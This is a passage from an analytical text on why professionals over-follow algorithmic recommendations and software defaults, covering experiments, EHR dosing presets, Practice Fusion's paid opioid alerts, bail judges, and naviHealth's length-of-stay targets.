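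The accuracy rates give a rough idea of how many mistaken rejections the requirement prevented. Workers with the requirement missed more of the four wrong figures, but their accuracy across all seven was still 2 points higher, so they must have done better on the three right ones. Two points over seven tables is 14 points in total, so mistaken rejections of the three right figures must have fallen by an average of roughly 5 points or more.

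Both groups saw the same figures from the same supposed AI, so a difference in trust can't explain why one group rejected fewer. However, the extra work included finding the right figure as well as typing it, and a worker can sense that a figure looks wrong without knowing which cell of the table holds the right one. This search may also have shown some workers that the AI's figure was correct. That would explain why they made fewer mistaken rejections, but not why they missed more errors.

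The requirement therefore discouraged both good and bad corrections. Whether this helps depends on how often the recommendation is right and on which mistakes do more damage. The figures in the experiment were wrong more than half the time, but the extra work did not reduce accuracy. If the tool had usually been right, workers would have had more chances to change a correct figure and fewer to miss a wrong one, so the same discouragement might have improved accuracy. In a hospital, though, one missed overdose can do more harm than many needless corrections.

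Beck and colleagues also offered half of the workers a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 pay, if they finished in the top 10 percent for accuracy. The bonus had no consistent effect, possibly because it was so small. The average worker could expect about 7.5 pence from it for checking ten tables, which took roughly a minute each. Some workers may also have been unable to do better however hard they tried. Workers caught 82 percent of the errors in which a digit was wrong, but only 31 percent of those that required understanding the definitions in the instructions.

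Trust seems to have mattered as well. About half of the workers had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and those with a more favorable view of it missed more errors. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. But whether workers first saw three correct figures or three wrong ones made no visible difference to how they treated the rest. They seem to have relied on the trust they already had instead of adjusting it to how well the AI performed.

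The crowdworkers' behavior is weak evidence of how a doctor or judge would behave. They had no patient or defendant to consider, and most had no training in emissions accounting. A professional has better reasons to correct a mistake, but may also have less time for each case and far more than ten cases to review.

### When only a rejection needs an explanation

Some workplaces make rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. The UK's Home Office, which is responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend cases for officials to act on. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must write an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. The campaign group learned this from training documents it obtained after a year of freedom of information requests.

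Suppose an official reviews 60 recommendations a day and must explain each rejection, which takes two minutes. If she doubts 15 of them, rejecting all 15 would take half an hour, while accepting them would take almost no time. She would probably still reject a recommendation to act against someone with a clear right to stay. The requirement would matter more when she has a doubt but would need to reread the file to put it into words.

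Privacy International also objects that officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The effect is less obvious here. An official might reject more freely if she knows she can reconsider, but after the shorter period ends, she can only change a rejection to an acceptance.

The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). IPIC applies business rules written by the department and is not a trained model. After accepting a recommendation, staff still have to enter the action in the main casework system to start it.

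An IPIC recommendation is not strictly a default, since no action follows if the official does nothing. Accepting may even take more total work than rejecting, if entering the action takes longer than writing an explanation. But an official who rejects the recommendation has to write the explanation when making the choice, while the work of entering an accepted action comes later and may fall at a less busy time or to a colleague.

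The two sides also disagree about how serious the tool's recommendations are. The Home Office told the ICO that the tool only suggests which case to work on next and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International says the training documents mention recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives EU citizens the right to stay in the UK. The ICO sided with the Home Office on the narrower question of whether the department could keep the remaining details secret.

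The training requirement and the Home Office's assurances do not show how officials behave. Finding that out would require figures on how often officials accept recommendations, ideally from before and after a change in the explanation rule.

In August 2025 Privacy International took the matter back to the regulator. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* covers IPIC and a second tool used in the electronic monitoring of migrants. It argues that "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that some decisions may in practice be fully automated, in breach of data protection law. IPIC still appears to be in place despite the complaint. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), published by the Open Rights Group in October, lists it among the AI tools that the immigration system is trying out or using.

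### Asking doctors to justify an antibiotic

Hospitals and clinics sometimes require this kind of extra effort on purpose. Last and colleagues give the example of EHRs that require physicians to type a justification when they prescribe an antibiotic. Doctors often prescribe these drugs for colds and other viral infections, which antibiotics can't cure, and writing a prescription can be quicker than explaining to a patient why he doesn't need one. Having to type a justification takes back some of the time saved.

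Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, a randomized trial in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Over 18 months, the share of visits that ended in an inappropriate antibiotic prescription fell from 23.2 to 5.2 percent at practices with accountable justification and from 24.1 to 13.1 percent at comparison practices. Accountable justification reduced the share by an estimated 7 percentage points.

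Prescribing also fell sharply at the comparison practices, so the 18-point drop may overstate the intervention's effect. All the clinicians had received education about antibiotics, and they may have prescribed more carefully because they knew researchers were watching.

Effort explains only part of the remaining 7 points. The EHR copied each justification into the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. A doctor could skip the typing and still prescribe, but she would face the embarrassment of a record showing that she had given no justification. Testing a version that asked for the same sentence and then deleted it would have shown how much the typing alone mattered.

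The trial also tested making the alternative easier. At some practices, a prompt suggested treatments other than antibiotics and offered orders for them, so doctors didn't have to think of one. Inappropriate prescribing there fell by an estimated 5 percentage points more than at the comparison practices, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore doesn't show whether it is better to make inappropriate prescribing harder or to make the alternatives easier.

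Requiring a reason is easier to defend here than in the IPIC case because good medical evidence shows that antibiotics are usually wrong for these patients. Most of the prescriptions the requirement discourages are ones doctors should not write. But requiring an explanation for every rejection of a tool's recommendation discourages people from rejecting bad recommendations as much as good ones, as the extra work did in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

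### Why clinicians dismiss so many alerts

Doctors spend much of the day closing warnings in the EHR, and Ancker and colleagues wrote in 2020 that clinicians override the large majority of decision support alerts. This may seem to contradict the claim that doctors are reluctant to go against software.

The rate at which clinicians override drug alerts varies widely. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found studies with override rates from 49 to 96 percent. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2013) reported a rate of 53 percent in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. In 2018, Nanji's group reported 73 percent for hospital inpatients.

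Alerts and defaults differ in what happens when the doctor does as little as possible. A preset dose becomes the prescription unless she changes it. An interruptive alert appears after she has chosen a drug, and if she closes it, her order stands. Following the advice takes more work than keeping the original drug, because she has to cancel the order, think of another drug and enter it.

Suppose closing an alert takes a doctor 2 seconds and following it takes 40. The alert is right for about 1 order in 20, and she would spend ten minutes to avoid the mistake it warns of. On average, following an alert is then worth 600 seconds divided by 20, or 30 seconds of her time, assuming the change does no harm when the alert is wrong. That is less than the extra 38 seconds it takes, so unless she can tell which alerts are right, she closes all of them. If the alert let her replace the order with one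 click, following it would take about as long as closing it, and she would have reason to follow it. INSPIRE's antibiotic prompt worked roughly this way.

Doctors are also often right to close alerts. Nanji, Slight and colleagues judged about half of the overrides in their outpatient study to be appropriate. Ancker and colleagues attribute alert fatigue partly to the number of alerts and how often they don't apply to the patient. A doctor who has closed hundreds of irrelevant warnings has good reason to expect the next one to be irrelevant too, so a high override rate can reflect her low opinion of the tool as well as the effort of following it.

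The outpatient study suggests that irrelevance only partly explains why doctors override alerts. Doctors overrode warnings about allergies and recommendations for patients with weak kidneys at nearly the same rate (77 and 78 percent), but 92 percent of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with only 12 percent of the kidney overrides. If doctors had judged each alert on its merits, they would have followed the kidney advice far more often than the allergy warnings. One likely reason they didn't is that weak kidneys often call for a different dose or drug, which takes time to work out. Doctors may also have stopped reading alerts closely enough to tell the two kinds apart.

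A trial could separate these explanations by showing the same kidney warning in two forms. The warning would interrupt one group of doctors after they entered a dose, as it does now. For the other group, the dose field would already contain the reduced dose, with the same warning text below it. If doctors override the advice because they think it is poor, both groups should reject the reduced dose about as often. If they override it because following it is a nuisance, most of the second group should leave the reduced dose in place.

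## What a default seems to say about the right choice

A doctor may leave a preset kidney dose in place to avoid the effort of changing it, but she may also be relying on an implied endorsement. Whoever set the dose probably knew something about dosing, so the preset is evidence about the right dose. She might then keep it even if changing it took no effort.

### Reading a preset as advice

McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein tested this reading of defaults in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006), which reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. When participants played policymakers, those who were willing to be organ donors, and who thought others ought to be, were more likely to make donation the default. Participants also inferred that a policymaker who made donation the default was more likely to be a donor and to think that people ought to donate.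 This inference was reasonable, since it matched how participants playing policymakers had behaved.

*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* reports a successful replication of three of the experiments with 602 Americans recruited online. The researchers added a version in which the policymaker set no default. Participants still made inferences about the policymaker's views, and a default of not enrolling seemed to them closer to having no default than a default of enrolling did. If the same is true of order screens, doctors would read a ticked box as advice more readily than an empty one, which might only mean that nobody had set a default.

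Those three experiments show that people draw the inference, but they don't measure how much it changes what people choose. *Default as advice* reports a survey experiment on hypothetical pension decisions that compared an ordinary preselected option with one stripped of its implied advice. The ordinary version changed choices by 19 to 28 percentage points. Much of that effect remained in the stripped version, which changed them by 11 to 22 points. The stripped version always had the smaller effect, as expected if people treat defaults as advice, but the difference was not statistically significant.

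### When the inference is sound

A default is good evidence of the right choice if the person who set it knows something the professional doesn't and wants the same result. In a 2011 comment on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*, McKenzie wrote that people are sensitive to how trustworthy a default's source is.

*Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2013) tested this with a card game played by 288 people, mostly students. In each round, one player had to decide whether a set of nine cards contained more red or more black. A second player, the setter, received a hint that was right 80 percent of the time and then preselected red or black. The decider saw two or five of the cards and could accept the preselected color or opt out, which took an extra click. There was no time limit.

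Everyone knew how accurate the hints were. The researchers varied only how the setters earned money, and the deciders also knew the payment rules.

| When setters earned money | Presets that matched the setter's hint | Presets the deciders accepted |
|---|---|---|
| When the decider was right | 98% | 90% |
| Half the setters as above, half as below | 75% | 74% |
| When the decider chose red | 56% | 58% |

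Someone who ignored the presets would still have accepted about half of them, because they would have matched what she already thought. The 58 percent in the last row is therefore close to the rate expected if the presets had no influence.

In the mixed group, deciders didn't know which kind of setter they had, so the color of the preset mattered. If the selfish setters always preselected red and the others always followed their hints, 75 of 100 presets would be red, and red would be right in 45 of those, or 60 percent. Black would be right in 20 of the other 25, or 80 percent. A preset that goes against its setter's interest is better evidence than one that serves it. Likewise, if a pharmacy earns more from brand-name drugs, doctors have more reason to trust its preset when it is a generic.

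Deciders who had better information than the setter almost always opted out when the preset contradicted it, whatever the setter's motive. When a selfish setter's preset contradicted their own cards, deciders with weaker information accepted it about 20 percent of the time, although the best rate would have been close to zero. As a result, those whose information was nearly as good as the setter's earned less than they would have by trusting their own cards.

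Doctors rarely know as much about a preset as these players did, because an order screen seldom shows who chose a number, when, or why. One senior surgeon quoted in *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* wondered whether a default might come from "an IT person in Wisconsin", where the software company Epic is based. Some presets were never meant as medical advice. Lord and colleagues report that the Memphis hospital introduced its 20-tablet default to speed up prescribing, so a doctor who took 20 tablets to be the recommended treatment would have been mistaken.

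A committee's choice can also become outdated. Its members may have shared the doctors' aims and used the best evidence of the time, but the preset stays on the screen after the evidence changes. If the committee then compares the preset with what doctors prescribe, the two may agree closely only because the doctors have been following the preset.

### From 30 doses to 12

Surgeons at the University of Michigan used an order set to prescribe opioids for tonsillectomy patients to take at home. For patients aged 12 or older, the default was 30 doses, the standard in the surgeons' division. In *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2022) found that patients reported taking a median of 6.5 doses, and a quarter reported taking more than about 14. In October 2020 the researchers lowered the default to 12, which they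 expected to be enough for most patients.

The researchers wanted to know whether the new number would change prescribing if nobody announced it. One of them, the chief of pediatric ear, nose and throat surgery, emailed the surgeons that the order set was changing but didn't say how. The new version appeared only at the children's hospital, so the general ear, nose and throat service served as a comparison group. The study covered 237 patients aged 12 to 25 and was not randomized. Most of the children's hospital patients were under 18, while most of the comparison patients were adults.

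Before the change, 1 of 70 prescriptions at the children's hospital was for exactly 12 doses. Afterward, 27 of 61 were. In the comparison service, the count fell from 2 of 46 to none of 60. The adjusted increase was 45.5 percentage points, or 45.3 in the later interview paper.

The average prescription fell from 22.3 to 16.1 doses at the children's hospital and from 33.7 to 30.4 in the comparison service. Chua and colleagues estimate that the new preset reduced doses by 29.2 percent, with a plausible range of about 12 to 43 percent. The unadjusted averages imply a reduction of about 20 percent, so the estimate depends partly on the statistical model.

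The surgeons almost certainly got the number 12 from the screen. They wrote 52 of the 61 later prescriptions through the order set, and 27 of those were for 12 doses. None of the nine prescriptions they wrote outside it was for 12.

When the old preset was 30, surgeons prescribed an average of 22.3, so they must often have departed from it. Some may have written prescriptions outside the order set, but others must have changed the number, which required looking at it. Inattention therefore may not explain all the prescriptions for 12. Some surgeons may have glanced at the new number, found it reasonable and left it unchanged.

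The evidence supported 12 better than 30, but the study was too small to show that 12 was enough for everyone. Patients' satisfaction with their pain control did not change. The share who needed a refill rose from 14 to 20 percent, while in the comparison service it fell from 54 to 43 percent. The adjusted difference of 22.6 points narrowly missed statistical significance. Patients also reported somewhat worse sleep relative to the comparison group.

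### Trusting the order set without judging the number

A year after this change, the researchers interviewed the 16 surgeons mentioned earlier, and none had noticed it. One senior surgeon accepted that the preset had changed his or her prescribing, but "not with my knowledge". A resident doubted that it had, because he or she hadn't noticed the change.

The residents said they accepted defaults both because they took them as recommendations and because changing them took effort. One said, "We're very hardwired to believe Epic." Another comment was that smarter people had built the order set using data, so it presumably had some thought behind it. A resident also described hurrying between operations and said surgeons in that position weren't going to override anything.

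Surgeons who didn't know that the number had changed can't have concluded that the hospital now recommended 12 instead of 30. If endorsement influenced them, they must have trusted the order set as a whole, assuming that someone had thought about whatever number it contained. Trusting the system without judging each number saves time and usually does no harm, but it could also lead surgeons to accept a wrong number that looked plausible. They do seem to catch absurd ones, since one resident mentioned presets that opened at far too many doses or at a single dose.

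The interviews are limited evidence for two reasons. First, residents worked in the children's service for only three months at a time, and some had never used both versions of the order set, so they had no change to notice. The senior surgeons are better evidence of whether prescribers noticed the change, but there were only five of them. Second, a surgeon who hadn't noticed the new preset could hardly remember why he had accepted it. The explanations were about defaults in general, so they can't show how many of the 27 prescriptions came from trust and how many from haste.

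Many of the surgeons became more supportive when they learned that the number came from patients' reports of what they had taken. That is a sensible response to learning who set a default and why, but the surgeons had to learn this from the interviewer because it wasn't in the order set.

### Alerts that a drug company paid for

Practice Fusion, a company that made electronic health record software, took advantage of doctors' trust in such software. According to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2020), the company supported itself through drug advertising instead of software sales. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle US criminal and civil investigations.

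According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion admitted that it asked an opioid manufacturer for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The company also admitted that the manufacturer's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it, and that Practice Fusion promoted the deal as a good return on investment because doctors would prescribe more of the drugs. Dorsey & Whitney report that, according to the criminal charge, the pain alerts were inconsistent with CDC guidelines.

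The government also alleged kickbacks for 13 other sponsored alerts. It said Practice Fusion had let drug companies choose the guidelines behind alerts, set the criteria for showing them and sometimes write the text. The company settled these civil claims without a finding of liability.

Practice Fusion sold alerts rather than preset orders, so the scheme depended more on doctors believing the advice than on saving them clicks. It is unclear how well the scheme worked. The Department of Justice says doctors wrote numerous prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019, but they might have written many of those prescriptions anyway.

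The deciders in the card game could discount a selfish setter's preset because they knew how the setter earned money, but Practice Fusion's users saw what looked like ordinary clinical advice. Under the settlement, the company must get an independent body's approval before using any sponsored alert, and it had to publish documents about the scheme. Outside approval probably protects doctors better than disclosure alone, since some deciders in the card game followed presets even when they knew the setter was selfish.

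### Whether expertise protects

One senior surgeon at Michigan, when asked whether presets signal appropriate prescribing, said that they can, "although not for me", and thought that busy residents relied on them heavily. The interview paper cites a 2018 study in which surgical residents were the least likely to depart from a new default, which partly supports the surgeon's view.

Other evidence suggests that seniority offers little protection. In the Michigan trial, the share of prescriptions for 12 doses did not differ between senior surgeons and residents, although 61 prescriptions are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Three of the five senior surgeons interviewed had written at least one 12-dose prescription. In Memphis, senior emergency doctors responded to the default's removal about as much as residents did.

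The card game suggests why, since better information about the specific question protected deciders there. A senior surgeon knows a great deal about tonsils and postoperative pain, but may never learn how many doses her patients leave unused. Her training may even mislead her. One senior surgeon said that many colleagues had learned that patients needed 50 doses or more, and might doubt that 12 was enough. A surgeon who overrode the preset for that reason would be resisting the default without making a better decision.

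*Are experienced people affected by a pre-set default option* (Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues, 2011) reports a field experiment with people who knew the subject well. The online registration form for a 2008 conference in Gothenburg asked environmental economists whether they wanted to pay to offset the carbon emissions from their flights. The price was 10 euros for those flying from within Europe and 40 euros for those flying from elsewhere. The researchers randomly preselected "yes", "no" or nothing, and analyzed the choices of 240 participants.

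When the form preselected "no", 39.3 percent paid for the offset, compared with 43.2 percent when it preselected "yes" and 46.8 percent when it preselected nothing. None of the differences was statistically significant. From this result and earlier studies of less experienced people, Löfgren and colleagues conclude that default effects weaken with experience.

This only modestly supports that conclusion. With about 80 people in each group, the true difference between the two defaults could plausibly be anywhere from 11 points in the wrong direction to 19 points in the right one. That range includes the 11-point jump that Ancker and colleagues found for opioid prescriptions. The experiment also had no group of inexperienced people making the same choice.

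Even if the default really had no effect on the environmental economists, their expertise might not be the reason. They probably had firm opinions about carbon offsets, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that the status quo matters less to people with strong preferences. The economists also had little reason to think that whoever designed the registration form knew more about offsets than they did. By contrast, the infection specialists who choose a hospital's preset may well know more than the doctor who sees it.

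### Trust in the setter and trust in the model

A doctor can revise her trust in a model's accuracy by comparing its estimates with what happens to her patients. The endorsement implied by a default depends instead on what the people who built the screen knew and wanted.

The card game separates the two kinds of trust. The setters' hints were equally accurate in every version, but acceptance fell from 90 to 58 percent as the setters' interests moved away from the deciders'. Doctors could likewise reject an accurate model's defaults because they suspect the hospital of trying to save money. Conversely, a doctor who thinks little of a model could keep the order it preselected because the hospital approved it.

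When a model's estimate determines the default, a doctor may accept it because she trusts the estimate, the committee that set the threshold for it, or both. Suppose the pneumonia order page preselects ceftriaxone because the model puts the patient's risk of a resistant infection at 4 percent, below the threshold of 10 percent. If the doctor learned that the model had begun to miss resistant infections, she should trust the estimate less. Learning that a drug company had paid for the threshold should make her trust the committee less, but the estimate would be as accurate as before.

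Researchers writing in Behavioral Scientist report that defaults designed to convey endorsement tended to have larger effects. But endorsement may not explain all of a default's influence. *Communicating through Defaults* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2025), the published version of the card-game research, reports a second experiment in which people were more likely to follow a default than equally informative advice. If the two were equally informative, something other than information about the right choice must have caused the extra compliance.

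## Why an error against the recommendation weighs more

If people follow a default more often than equally informative advice, this may be because being wrong feels worse after rejecting the default than after accepting it. This explanation combines reference dependence with loss aversion.

Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a shortfall from a reference point, such as an expected outcome, more strongly than an equal gain above it. For example, someone who will risk losing $100 on a coin toss only if she could win at least $200 gives losses twice the weight of gains. Reference points and loss aversion are both central to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979.

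McLaughlin and Spiess apply these ideas to algorithms by treating the recommended action as the reference point. Suppose software recommends keeping a patient in hospital overnight after he fainted, but the doctor sends him home. If he collapses, she compares the collapse with the uneventful night he would have had on the ward. If he is fine, she has spared him an unnecessary stay, but this success matters less to her than the collapse would have.

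### How the extra loss changes the threshold

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a professional chooses between a safe action, such as keeping a patient in the hospital, and a risky one, such as sending him home. Keeping a patient who would have been fine at home results in a loss of c_I, and sending home a patient who then collapses results in a loss of c_II. The hospital and the doctor agree on these losses. But the doctor also bears a personal loss, Δ_II, if she sends a patient home against a recommendation to keep him and he collapses.

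Let p be the probability of a collapse, as the doctor estimates it after seeing the recommendation. If she keeps the patient, her expected loss is (1 − p) × c_I. If she sends him home against the recommendation, it is p × (c_II + Δ_II). She therefore sends him home only if

p × (c_II + Δ_II) ≤ (1 − p) × c_I

which rearranges to

p ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

Suppose a needless stay counts as a loss of 1 and a collapse at home as a loss of 3. Without the extra loss, the doctor sends home anyone whose risk of collapse is 25 percent or less. An extra loss of 4 lowers that threshold to 12.5 percent. She now keeps a patient with a 20 percent risk, although he should go home under the losses of 1 and 3 that she and the hospital agree on.

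The recommendation gives her information about the patient, which changes p, as good advice should. It also lowers the risk she is willing to accept, which produces over-adherence.

### The cost of too few overrides

McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this with an example in which the doctor and the software each have half of the relevant information. The doctor's signal, H, might summarize what she learns by talking to the patient, and the software's signal, M, what it finds in his record. Each signal is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither predicts the other. The patient will collapse if H and M add up to at least 1. The software recommends keeping him if M is above 1/2 and sending him home otherwise. The doctor sees the recommendation but not M.

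Without the software, a signal H of 0.1 means a 10 percent risk. If the software recommends keeping the patient, the doctor learns that M is in the upper half of its range, which doubles the risk to 20 percent. With a threshold of 25 percent, she overrides this recommendation only if H is 0.125 or less, so she overrides it for 12.5 percent of the patients who receive it. If the extra loss lowers her threshold to 12.5 percent, she overrides it for only 6.25 percent.

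The table shows the average results for 512 patients, a number that makes every count a whole number. The costs do not include the doctor's personal loss.

| | No recommendation | Recommendation, no extra loss | Recommendation, extra loss of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who collapse after going home | 16 | 8 | 5 |
| Patients kept needlessly | 144 | 72 | 85 |
| Total cost | 192 | 96 | 100 |
| Average cost per patient | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.195 |

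The recommendation halves the loss from the doctor's mistakes, and the extra loss offsets only a small part of that reduction. Even a doctor who never dared to override a recommendation to keep a patient would have a total loss of only 112, compared with 192 without the software.

The extra loss still keeps the doctor from using some of what she knows. The software recommends keeping 256 of the 512 patients. Without the extra loss, she sends 32 of them home, and 28 are fine. With it, she sends home only 16, and 15 are fine. Of the 16 patients she now keeps, 3 would have collapsed and 13 would have been fine. Keeping them avoids 9 units of harm but adds 13 units of needless stays.

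A hospital could easily mistake this for an improvement, because the share of the doctor's overrides that turn out well rises from 88 to 94 percent. The share rises because she now overrides only in the clearest cases. The hospital would notice its mistake only if it also counted the patients she should have sent home.

### When a recommendation is worse than none

In that example, the software has as much information as the doctor. If it had very little, the extra loss could do more harm than the information did good. Suppose the doctor's own examination puts 100 patients at a 20 percent risk, and software with nothing useful to add recommends keeping all of them. Without the extra loss, she would send them home, and 20 would collapse, for a total loss of 60. With an extra loss of 4, she keeps them all, and the 80 needless stays bring a total loss of 80.

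McLaughlin and Spiess prove the stronger result that in some settings every possible rule for giving recommendations does worse than giving none. This cannot happen if the doctor bears no extra loss and understands how the software works, because she can ignore uninformative advice.

In the model, the extra loss matters most when the right decision is hard to see. A doctor who is certain that a patient will be fine has no mistake to fear, so she overrides the recommendation however large the extra loss is. In a borderline case, she may well be wrong whatever she decides, and following the recommendation protects her from the extra loss. This is why McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding some borderline recommendations.

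The model also assumes that professionals use their own information well, which they may not. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than a bail algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. In such a court, pressure to follow the algorithm would waste little information and might improve decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that the extra loss could also help if a professional and the tool's designer disagreed about how bad each mistake was.

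### Loss aversion and fear of blame

The extra loss could come from the doctor's own psychology or from the institution she works in. McLaughlin and Spiess show that loss aversion alone would be enough.

Suppose again that the software recommends keeping the patient and the doctor sends him home. If he collapses, the result is 3 units worse than if she had followed the recommendation. If he is fine, it is 1 unit better. If she weighs losses 2.33 times as heavily as gains, the collapse feels like a loss of 7. She therefore sends him home only if 7 × p is no more than 1 − p, which again gives a threshold of 1/8. So weighting losses 2.33 times as heavily has the same effect here as an extra loss of 4.

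Loss aversion should also make doctors too slow to reject reassuring advice. If the software recommends sending a patient home and the doctor keeps the patient needlessly, that mistake would feel like a loss of 2.33 instead of 1. Adding this to the example raises the total loss for the 512 patients from 100 to 109. Fewer patients stay needlessly, but the number who collapse at home rises from 5 to about 13.

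Institutions tend to punish professionals more for missing a danger than for being too cautious. A doctor sued for malpractice has to show that she followed accepted practice, which is harder if she is on record as having rejected a recommendation. An unnecessary test, by contrast, rarely causes an outcry. A judge who jails a harmless defendant is even less likely to be blamed, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. Fear of blame should therefore make professionals much more reluctant to reject a cautious recommendation than a reassuring one.

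The effort of overriding a recommendation can lead to the same number of overrides as an extra loss for wrong ones. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed loss from every override, right or wrong. In the example, a fixed loss of 0.5 would lower the doctor's threshold to 1/8, just as an extra loss of 4 for wrong overrides does. But if the fixed loss were greater than 1, she would keep even a patient she knew would be fine, because sparing him the stay would not be worth the effort.

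Doubling the harm from both mistakes could help separate these explanations. A flat penalty of 0.5 would then matter less, and the doctor's threshold would rise from 12.5 to about 19 percent. Under loss aversion, the feared loss would also double, so the threshold would stay at 12.5 percent.

### Judges before an election

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied how judges respond to a bail algorithm around elections. An election makes the consequences of a mistake worse for the judge but adds no information about the defendant. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election in competitive partisan races became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterward.

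The study covered 38,953 bail hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 faced re-election in 2017, and the others were the comparison group. According to Angelova and colleagues, in each group the algorithm recommended detention in 20 percent of cases and 43 percent of defendants faced a felony charge, so differences in the cases are unlikely to explain the change.

Judges could have followed the algorithm much more often than they did. Over the whole period, they released 67 percent of the defendants it recommended detaining and 88 percent of those it recommended releasing. Their behavior changed with the electoral calendar, so a lasting change in their trust in the algorithm can't explain the shift.

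An extra institutional loss for errors against the recommendation could explain the result, but so could a general fear of releasing someone dangerous. Before an election, any crime by a released defendant may hurt the judge, whether or not an algorithm recommended detention. In the model, that would raise c_II, the ordinary loss from a harmful risk. The formula adds c_II to the extra loss, Δ_II, so raising c_II from 3 to 7 lowers the threshold as much as an extra loss of 4.

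A judge who feared crime in general would also detain more of the defendants whom the algorithm recommends releasing, whereas a judge who feared only going against the algorithm would not. Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, suggests that recommendations matter. Albright argues that they give judges "cover", because a mistake has milder consequences for a judge if it matches the recommendation.

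Pretrial misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again) changed little before the election, so the judges' extra caution seems to have done little to protect the public. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of public scrutiny does not make judges use algorithms more effectively.

### A 1 percent target at naviHealth

An employer can also directly penalize departures from an algorithm. The US company naviHealth manages nursing home care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients. A case manager runs the algorithm, gathers the medical records and recommends whether to continue payment. A physician employed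 by naviHealth makes the final decision.

Ross and Herman (2023) investigated the company for the health news outlet STAT. They obtained internal documents showing that the company's 2022 target for case managers was to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the length the algorithm predicted. For 2023, the company narrowed the target to less than 1 percent.

The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay a combined 101 days at most. A single patient who needed four more days would push the case manager over the target unless others left early. The 2023 total included patients who soon went back to the hospital, so their short stays could offset another patient's long one.

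Former case managers told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her for missing its performance goals, including this target, and for filing documents late. One training document said that if a nurse thought a patient was not safe to leave, case managers should point out that the prediction came from similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

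UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool to deny care or encourage its employees to do so. It says that medical directors decide coverage by applying Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the target was one of several performance measures, and that supervisors looked into the reasons for a missed target.

A predicted length of stay has no action attached to it, but the former employees said the target made it close to a default, because payment would end around the predicted date unless someone made a case for more time. Several of them had found the algorithm useful for understanding what patients were likely to need, and objected only to how the company applied it. Case managers could evidently comply with a prediction they didn't believe. One whom Ross and Herman watched at work immediately doubted an estimate of 17 days for a man in his 80s with a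 broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease.

This pressure differs from the extra loss in the model, which a professional bears only if an override turns out to be a mistake. At naviHealth, an extra day counted toward the total even if the patient clearly needed it. The target therefore works more like the flat cost, which can lead people to follow recommendations they know are wrong.

Physicians may also have issued some of the denials in haste. In 2021, employees complained internally that physicians had ended payment for patients whom case managers had marked as not ready to leave, including two who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one of the physicians "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trained its physicians to read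 every document.

None of this measures how much the target changed decisions. A Senate investigation cited in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth also hired many more clinical staff and standardized their training after the 2020 purchase, so the target may account for only part of the rise.

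### What the lawsuit could reveal

The order comes from a lawsuit that two patients' families filed in November 2023, and the case may eventually provide better evidence. A judge dismissed several of their claims but let them argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, under which clinical staff and physicians were to make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth changed naviHealth's name to Home & Community Care in 2024, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* in Becker's. The company says the suit has no merit.

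In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and medical directors. Those records could show whether employees were penalized for departing from the predictions, and whether this began when the company adopted the algorithm. The court has not decided whether nH Predict was used to determine coverage.

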